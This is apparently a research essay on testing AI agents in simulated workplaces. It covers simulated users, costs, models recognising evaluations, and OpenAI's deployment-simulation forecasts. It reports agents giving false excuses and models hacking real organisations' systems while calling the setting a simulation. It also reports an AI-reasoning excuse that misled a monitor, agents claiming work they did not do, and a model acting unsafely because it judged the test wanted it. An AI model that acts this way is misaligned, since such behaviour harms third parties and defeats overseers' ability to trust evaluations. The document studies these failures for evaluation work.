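*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) uses software to generate an entire company. The tester chooses an industry, a size, a business model and a set of business applications, and the generator creates employees, customers and records that are consistent with one another. The same settings always produce the same company.

The agent then reaches the data through simulated versions of commercial products. According to *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), an agent reads the simulated version of Zendesk, a customer-support system, with the same commands it would use on the real one. TheAgentCompany runs the real programs instead, which is more exact, but many commercial products are not available to copy.

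Because the generator has access to every record, it can calculate the right answer to each question automatically. The agents can read the data but not change it, so they can't tamper with the records used for grading. This restriction also means the benchmark can't show whether an agent would delete the wrong file or approve the wrong payment.

*Era by Eon* (2026) describes a generated company labelled as having 1,000 employees. It has 3,000 support tickets, 9,880 issue-tracker entries and 2,367 documents, but only 1,918 chat messages, about two per employee. A real company of that size would probably send more than that in a morning. Anyone testing how an agent responds to office politics or informal requests would need to add most of the conversation themselves. Eon, which developed the benchmark, also sells the product that generates the company, so an outside check of the simulation's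 realism would be valuable.

### Simulated users compared with real people

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulated customers were easier to help. They gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. People wrote short messages 29% of the time and were polite in 15% of their messages. For GPT-4o, the figures were 1% and 49%. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

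Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks it had always failed with simulated users, but only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Part of these differences may be chance, because an agent that failed a task in five simulated runs might have succeeded in a sixth.

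Across all six levels, success rates with simulated and real American users differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The overall averages were only about five points apart because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so a tester who compared only those averages would have missed most of the error. Changing the language model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% across the full set of retail tasks.

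The average gap between simulation and reality was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% with the second. A benefits office that tested only with simulated claimants could easily miss that its agent serves some claimants worse.

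The people in both studies were playing a part, so they had little reason to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a simulator the conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages.

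For customers who eventually paid, the real and simulated versions were almost equally close to a purchase. For those who did not, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulator made people who were losing interest sound as if they were still considering the purchase. Telling it that it could be impatient or uninterested hardly reduced the difference between the two groups, because it also made the eventual buyers too reluctant.

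Claimants may be more persistent than people looking for a partner because they need the money, but some still abandon claims when the process becomes confusing. A simulated claimant who patiently answers a sixth request for documents would hide that problem.

Simulated messages can look convincing even when the simulated person behaves unrealistically. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), judges preferred real contact-centre conversations to those from the best simulator in only 59% of comparisons, close to chance. Experienced service workers rated the simulated customers in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) 4.12 out of 5 for realism on average. Neither result shows whether a real customer would have complained, agreed or left at the same point.

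A company with its own customers can make a more direct comparison. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with real ones at Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil. The customer wrote a total of 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real conversations, but in only 22% of the simulated ones. Staff who knew the service read 50 simulated conversations and recognised 70% of them as simulated.

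The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of Nubank's agent. That is encouraging for a bank that only needs to choose between versions. Imperfect traffic models can similarly pick out the best planner. But four versions are too few to show that the simulation will usually rank them correctly.

### What a simulated workplace costs

Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours creating the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, or roughly 17 hours per task. The paper gives no budget, and most of the 20 were co-authors, but at an assumed $50 an hour the work would have cost about $150,000, or $860 per task. AI companies also buy environments like these to train their agents, but they rarely publish the prices, and the cost of a university benchmark is a weak guide to what a company would pay.

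Running costs are better documented. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests American tax and benefit calculations, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) has 75 healthcare tasks, and Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* covers the work of financial analysts. These are the reported costs for the top scorer on each test:

| Test | Top scorer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyEngine, one household | GPT-6 Sol | 95.0% | $0.03 |
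| *WorkBench Revisited* | Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | $0.36 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 result | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | $4.20 |
| *HealthAgentBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.3% | $4.72 |
| Vals AI | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | $4.83 |

The healthcare figure is the $354 cost of a full run divided by 75 tasks. All the figures cover model usage but not staff costs.

Writing new tasks can cost far more than running them. By the exposure formula, showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes 3,000 tasks without a failure. Running them at $4.83 each would cost about $14,500. Writing 3,000 different tasks at 17 hours each would take 51,000 hours and cost about $2.6 million at the same assumed wage. Repeating the original 175 tasks would be much cheaper, but it would test only 175 situations. A generator such as Era could reduce the cost of writing tasks, provided its tasks differ in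 ways that affect the agent's performance.

The work is different for a company that already has an agent in use. Nubank could produce 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulator to the agent. Engineers had to match the format of the simulated tools to that of the real ones and update it as the real ones changed. Alcobaça and colleagues note that this approach does not test the real databases, delays, or the lasting effects of the agent's actions.

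### Routine claims and an improper order

Suppose the benefits office wants to know how accurately its agent handles routine changes of income. Calculating the benefit is probably the easiest part. In PolicyEngine's test, the best model gave exactly the right amount 95% of the time, and the office could let the agent use an ordinary calculator program. More of the difficulty lies in collecting the right facts from people and records. A test of routine accuracy would need:

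- a resettable copy of the case-management and permissions software
- invented households whose records contain realistic gaps, duplicates and contradictions
- the benefit rules in force on each date, including recent changes
- payroll data that sometimes arrives late or disagrees with the payslip
- claimants who misunderstand questions, send the wrong document or stop replying
- a caseworker who signs correct drafts and returns faulty ones
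- the expected changes to each record, with a panel of caseworkers to decide the ambiguous cases

The office can base much of this on its own closed cases, with names and other identifying details changed. It can also check the simulated claimants against real letters, as Nubank did with its customers.

Suppose the office also wants to know how the agent responds to an improper order. At the end of the month, a manager tells it to refuse 40 incomplete claims so that the office meets its processing target. The rules allow a refusal only if the claimant has not replied for 28 days, and 25 of the 40 claimants still have time to reply. The routine test includes almost none of what this scenario requires.

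*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows how much a test like this may need to include. It simulates a company chat in which AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Private messages reveal that two of the employees refuse to work with a colleague because of harassment, but one of the two has to work with that colleague. Another agent keeps asking for their reasons. The researchers also gave each employee a work history and calendar, so they could check whether an agent's excuse was true.

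Of the 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The results also depended heavily on small details of the set-up. 71% of agents revealed the private preference when they had no instruction about confidentiality, compared with 1% under a strong instruction. A test of the benefits agent would therefore need to use the office's real instructions, because a paraphrase could change the result.

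For the manager's order, the designers would have to add:

- **Authority.** The agent needs an organisation chart, a record of what managers may decide, and a history of legitimate orders from the same manager. Otherwise any order from a manager would stand out as the test.
- **Pressure.** Earlier messages should explain the target and what happens if the office misses it. The manager should also respond to objections.
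- **Evidence.** The files must contain the dates that show which 25 refusals would break the rules, without a note pointing this out.
- **Freedom to do wrong.** If the software blocks early refusals, the test shows that the block works but not what the agent would have done without it.
- **Somewhere to turn.** The agent needs a caseworker, a legal team or a complaints procedure, and each of them has to give a believable reply.

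This test should differ from *Trilemma* on the last item. Taraz and colleagues told their agents not to hand the decision to anyone else and removed a coworker who could have taken over the work, which made the conflict harder to avoid. In a benefits office, referring the order to someone else may be the right response, so a test without that option could leave out the best answer.

The simulated manager is likely to be the weakest part. If language models play managers the way they play customers, the manager may politely withdraw the order at the first objection. The school bus failures also suggest that the test should continue after the agent first refuses, because the agent may give in at the third message. A scene this dramatic may also make the agent suspect that it is being tested.

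Counting refusals isn't enough to score an agent. An agent that rejects the whole order protects the 25 claimants but ignores a legitimate instruction about the other 15. An agent that processes those 15 and tells nobody about the rest keeps its own records correct, but the manager may give the remaining claims to someone else. The office has to decide in advance which of these responses it would accept from a human caseworker.

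## When the agent can tell it is being tested

A language model may recognise the manager's improper order as a test. Driving software has a milder version of this problem, because engineers can overfit a planner to one simulator's quirks. But the planner doesn't reason about being assessed, so it can't choose to drive more carefully during a test. A manufacturer would have to program that behaviour in, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A language model needs no such programming, because it has learned from text that describes benchmarks and safety tests, and it can reason about whether the manager is real.

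More testing helps less with this problem than with overfitting. A second simulator often exposes an overfitted planner because the simulated cars brake differently, but an agent that recognises both simulations as tests can behave well in both.

Recognizing the test can also bias results in the other direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences. In the benefits office, one agent might protect the 25 claimants during the test and wrongly refuse real ones later, so the test would give false confidence. Another might raise a false alarm by refusing invented claimants because nobody will go hungry, even though it would have protected real ones.

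### How easily models recognise tests

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real conversations. OpenAI made the model and employs the researchers. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts the model had produced in tests and in real ChatGPT conversations, and judged which kind each was. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations.

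The tests included public coding and mathematics benchmarks, private OpenAI benchmarks, and safety tests that tempt a model to cheat or scheme. GPT-5.2 recognised the private tests as easily as the public ones, so it can't simply have memorised published questions. The cues in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style wording or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

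If a model behaved better whenever it suspected a test, conventional tests would therefore show only how it behaves in the roughly one in twenty real conversations where it suspects one. Williams and colleagues got much closer to real use by replaying the openings of real conversations. All their measures of test awareness then came within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

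A model that can identify a test when somebody asks may not think about the question otherwise, and a model that does think about it may still behave as usual. Williams and colleagues measured stated suspicion separately, along with "metagaming", which means reasoning about how the model's work is overseen:

| | Conventional safety tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test when asked | at least 98.9% | 5.38% |
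| Model's reasoning mentions a safety test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model's reasoning shows metagaming | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

A developer that counted only stated suspicion would conclude that most of these tests went unnoticed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer comparing stated suspicion in tests and in real use, and warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

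Researchers can also look for awareness inside a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, it scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time. The information is therefore present, but the model may not use it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 models with publicly available weights. Twenty-four recognised tests better than chance, though none came close to GPT-5.2's near-perfect results. The researchers found only weak relationships among how well a model detected tests, how much its behaviour changed and how easily they could control that change. A low detection score is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real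 use.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which stated suspicion had little effect on behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing this reasoning increased them. That experiment is stronger evidence of causation because the researchers changed the reasoning directly. The effect probably depends on the model and on the kind of misbehaviour the test is designed to elicit.

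An evaluator can check for changed behaviour by altering one detail and keeping everything else the same. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) did this with 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, collecting more than 600,000 samples. One of the 12 details it varied was whether a human would review the agent's actions. This was not among the details with the largest effects, which included instructions to act independently and conflicts between the agent's goals and the humans' goals. A hint of human review is not quite the same as a hint of a test, but an evaluator could use the same method for the benefits office, running the manager's order with and without a note that auditors check every refusal and comparing the results.

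### The price of a more convincing test

The best figures on the cost of realism come from Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They started with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a Petri test, a language model called the auditor works from a short description of what to test and writes everything the tested agent sees: its instructions, the user's messages and the results of its tool calls.

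The tested model was shown a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is how often it picked the simulated one, so 50% means it cannot tell them apart.

Their first method, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's moves before the agent sees it:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next move, such as a message from the manager.
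2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites each draft, and a copy of the tested model picks the more convincing version. The criticism and rewriting then happen once more.
4. The four surviving versions compete in pairs, and the agent receives the winner.

This takes 32 model calls per turn, compared with two in an ordinary Petri test. It had these effects on four models:

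| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Cost per test before | Cost per test after | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 | 29 |

The costs are estimates that assume efficient software. An Opus 4.8 test actually cost about $79 because of a fault in how the team's program reused earlier text.

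Even after this spending, Opus 4.8 picked the real transcript 93% of the time. However, a model that can pick it from a pair wouldn't necessarily have become suspicious on its own. Stated suspicion fell for all four models, although GPT-5.5 had shown very little to begin with. One of the researchers also rated suspicion by hand, mostly without knowing which method had produced each transcript. The refined test scored lower in 31 of 52 pairs and higher in four. These ratings are useful support because the win rate may overstate how well the method works, since copies of the tested model choose the auditor's moves and later judge the result.

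The 23-fold increase starts from a very low price. A refined run costs $34, while writing one task for TheAgentCompany cost about $860 at the wage assumed earlier. The cost becomes serious when a claim needs many runs. Supporting a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs, which would cost about $4,300 with ordinary Petri tests of Opus 4.8 and $101,000 with refined ones.

Checking realism was also expensive. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent roughly $200,000 on the reported experiments, including about $101,000 on producing the tests and $92,000 on comparing them with real transcripts.

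A simulation that convinces one model may also fail to convince the next. In a related experiment, ordinary Petri tests had a win rate of 66% with the small Claude model Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. A simulated office may therefore need updating even if the real office hasn't changed, because the agent has become better at recognising the simulation.

### Using the agent's real software

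The second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding harness, the program that gives the model instructions and tools when it works for programmers. The standing instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders are therefore the same as in real use. DISH intercepts the messages between the harness and the model, so the auditor can still control what the model sees.

On 24 coding tests, half of them reworded copies of the others, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Only the Sonnet and GPT-5.5 improvements were statistically significant, and stated suspicion did not fall. Adding critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, but GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

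The real harness, like the real chassis in the model-car experiment, leaves other parts artificial, because a language model still makes up the files and command results.

### When realism removes the test

Critique refinement can make a test more convincing by leaving out what it was supposed to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a judge score how closely each test followed its original description, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. It fell less for the other models, partly because they gave better feedback. Opus 4.8 mentioned the test's specific purpose in 49% of its critiques, compared with only 9% for GPT-5.5.

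One test put the agent in charge of monitoring emissions at a power station. In the ordinary version, GPT-5.5 found falsified figures, was bluntly ordered to stand down and notified the regulator anyway. In the refined version, nobody gave that order, no permit limit had been exceeded and the plant manager could still be reached. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. It looks much more restrained in the refined version, but it was also in a different situation. The benefits office test could have the same problem if refining it turned the manager's improper order into a polite question about the backlog.

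The realism gains held up in tests that stayed close to their descriptions, so drifting off the subject doesn't explain all of them. Some of the refined tests also exposed faults that the ordinary ones had missed. Sonnet 4.6 refused to help when the auditor openly described an illegal drug marketplace, but when the same marketplace looked like an ordinary online shop, it searched for sellers and ranked them before identifying its mistake. Opus 4.8 more often reported work it had not done, such as sending an email when it had no email tool.

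The refined tests were longer and their harmful requests less obvious. Either change could cause more mistakes in a model that never thought about being tested, so the misbehavior may not be due to the models no longer suspecting a test. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would have to keep the request the same and change only the signs of a simulation.

### Longer tests for the same money

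Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar budget to give the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try a different approach. The auditor typically made five to nine attempts per test. For all three models they tried, the worst attempt showed more misconduct than either the ordinary test or the refined one.

Some of this comes from picking the worst of several attempts. Later attempts also tended to depart from the original purpose. Among attempts that stayed close to that purpose, the worst behaviour from Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36 for misconduct, almost the same as the 0.35 in the refined tests.

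The longer tests were less realistic. With Sonnet 4.6, the most convincing attempt had a win rate of 18%, while critique refinement had 28% on the same comparison. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the attempt was no better than an ordinary test.

A developer that wants to find as many faults as possible should probably pay for longer tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend this for current models, which they say rarely appear to game tests. Realism matters more if the developer wants to cite good behaviour as evidence of safety, because that behaviour is weak evidence if the agent recognised every test. Realism may matter less for routine calculations. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability, so the benefits office could reserve the expensive method for scenes like the manager's order.

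### Ordinary tasks in simulated surroundings

A model might recognise a test because the task is strange or because the surroundings are wrong. To separate the two, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, so that the tasks were ordinary, and had the auditor simulate the rest. Critique refinement and the real harness each helped most of the models, but the best result from either method alone stayed below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Combining them did not reliably help. The models could apparently still recognise the test from the simulated files and command results.

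*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports an earlier, more encouraging result from a simulated coding environment developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. None of the tested models could reliably distinguish the simulated transcripts from real ones. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so their results don't contradict each other, but the newer one suggests that evaluators should repeat the check with each new model.

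Even if the simulated surroundings were perfect, a strange task could still suggest to the agent that it is being tested. Suppose an agent receives orders like the manager's in 99 tests for every real case. With no other clue, it would be right 99% of the time if it guessed that such an order was a test. Better simulation can't change those odds, but an evaluator can make the test less conspicuous by placing it in the middle of routine work.

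### Do better pictures help?

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests language models that control robots on 11 laboratory and household tasks in which an innocent instruction would cause harm. In one, the robot has to put away a knife, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Early versions presented the danger immediately, and models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before it.

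Each task has six forms. In four, the model gives a single answer based on text or a picture. The other two are closed-loop, with the model choosing one action at a time, and in one of these it sees camera images from a simulated robot arm. The images are not photorealistic, yet models rarely mentioned that the setting was simulated. Where reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones.

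Visual realism therefore doesn't seem to be the main cue. A model may be more likely to suspect a test when it gets the whole story at once than when events unfold. The evidence is limited, though, because Alt did not compare cheap and expensive images of the same scene, and the 6% also includes the closed-loop version without images. Most of the stated suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the two GPT models' reasoning was rarely visible.

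DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Across all six models, unsafe actions rose from 21% in the single-answer forms to 43% in the closed-loop ones. Falling suspicion can explain little of that rise. If suspicion made the same 15-point difference for every model, a 13-point fall in suspicion would add only about two points to the rate of unsafe actions. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model safer. In one episode, DeepSeek decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed bleach with acid.

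This is a reason for evaluators of office agents to spend money on making the order of events, the records and the other people realistic before making the screens look perfect.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

An agent can also treat the real world as a test. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each one, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target as part of a security exercise. The instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercise and left it connected. The models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

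The models did not all make the same mistake. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a complete copy. It stopped when it discovered that the internet was real, though in most reruns from earlier points it carried on.

Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. In July 2026 Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers edited the transcript to make the setting look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece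 by piece, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now describes this as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

This makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. A judge that counts statements such as "this is a simulation" would record Mythos 5 as aware of a test, although the model was wrong and may partly have been making an excuse. The excuse also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to its reasoning and about 50% without it.

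Anthropic did not find a single cause. One possibility is that models train mostly in simulations and learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated, which was true. If this explanation is right, adding more realistic simulations to training could make the problem worse unless the training also penalises harmful acts inside them.

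Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, and this time they were right, so the replication can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were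 real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognising the test.

Telling an agent that its surroundings are simulated is therefore a poor safety measure. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. A benefits office should disconnect its test system from real payments, letters and claimant records, so that a mistaken agent can't reach them. It could also run a test that tells the agent every claimant is invented, then lets it find a working phone number and a realistic reply from a worried tenant. The agent should stop and ask a caseworker before it refuses another claim.

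## Checking whether a simulation predicts real use

An agent may behave differently in a simulation than in real use even if it doesn't recognise the simulation. A developer can check for this directly by using the simulation to predict how often the agent will misbehave after release, then comparing that prediction with how often it does. OpenAI has tried this on several of its models with a method called deployment simulation.

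### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user and discard the rest.
2. Give the new model what remains and let it write the next answer.
3. Search these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader, a language model with fixed instructions, check every answer for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
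5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

As with log replay in driving, the recording can't respond to anything new. The method avoids this problem by stopping after one answer, before the user would reply.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. These users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and programmers' direct use of the models, so its forecasts don't cover those.

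They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions in March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

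### How good the forecasts were

These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
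| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

Across all three forecast models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would correlate well with the real rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates. The typical error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

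The simulation did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that earlier models answered badly and cover nine of the harmful content categories. Among 13 cases in which a behaviour's rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the existing tests in seven (54%).

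Three of the existing tests' six wrong predictions were about extremism. Every model had a perfect score there, so the tests predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, the one model with blind forecasts. The simulation was right in all four, and the existing tests were right in two.

### Compared with assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave just as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that simulation would beat this forecast, and overall it did not. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average.

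The score measures how unlikely the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a rare behaviour with real rate θ and forecast rate p, the penalty is approximately

θ ln(θ/p) − θ + p

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, which gives a penalty of 35.2 × ln(35.2/1.7) − 35.2 + 1.7, or about 73. Using the previous model's rate of 11 as the forecast gives a penalty of about 17, so the simulation did worse by 56. It did worse by another 100 on fabricated facts and better by 97 on lying about tools. These three categories largely determined the result because the same proportional error adds a larger penalty when a behaviour is common. The extremism forecast was 3.5 times too low but barely affected the average. The score also doesn't account for how much harm each behaviour does.

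The researchers point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. Before a release, a developer needs to know how far to trust a large predicted change. In the published figures, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from the previous model's real rate by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories, and the direction was right in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was a large fall, but the real rate rose.

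Comparing one simulation with another removes part of this problem. The simulated harassment rates were 37.6 for the old model and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggests almost no change. The real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The simulated rates were too low for both models, so the apparent fall came from comparing the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 with the real rate for the old model. When both rates are simulated, any error that is the same for both models cancels out, as in the pairing method for driving tests.

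This affected how people read the next forecast. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to replay GPT-5.4 conversations and published the results in the model's system card, a safety report that accompanies a release. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi noted large reductions in some kinds of dishonesty, but thought the two models were about even when the rates for both were simulated.

### Separating the sources of error

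A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people start having different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release. This gave them three rates for each behaviour:

- A: GPT-5.4 answering old conversations in the simulation (the forecast)
- B: GPT-5.4 answering its own users' conversations in the simulation
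- C: GPT-5.4 answering its own users in real use

B and C involve the same model and the same kind of conversations, so C/B measures the error from the environment. A and B use the same environment, so B/A measures the error from the change in conversations. The total error, C/A, is the product of the two. If the environment halves a rate and the change in conversations doubles it, the forecast will be right only because the two errors cancel.

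With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from that used to serve real users. They have since corrected this. Calculator hacking also depends on how the browser tool behaves, so a poor copy of the tools could easily distort it.

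The age of the conversations was a smaller problem, but it still mattered. Those used for the GPT-5.4 forecast ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the forecast period began. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that weekly variation came from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions. The researchers now think a smaller sample of very recent conversations might have worked better than one drawn from a longer period.

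Before a release, a developer can measure the environment's error by simulating the currently deployed model and comparing the result with that model's record in real use. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for the GPT-5.6 system card and found a median error of a factor of 1.5.

### Replaying a coding agent's work

A coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other services, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues used a tool simulator instead and gave this language model four kinds of information:

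- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same call, including any temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many of the agent's commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

They tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees coding with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each session with simulated tools, and a judge model had to pick out the real version. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of information, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The simulated coding tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues were much less convincing, but their tests required a language model to invent the files.

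The 49.5% applies only to sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Tasks that depend on a colleague's reply or a changing cloud service would be harder to reconstruct. The original session is also less useful when the new agent takes a different approach, which is when a new kind of failure seems most likely. Both the simulator and the judge used GPT-5.4. When OpenAI later used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the win rates were 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions and 42.6% for those of its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

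A high win rate shows that the sessions look alike, but not that the simulation predicts misbehaviour. The researchers tested prediction by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the simulated and real misbehaviour rates as "just about" within the margin of error.

### Forecasts for later models

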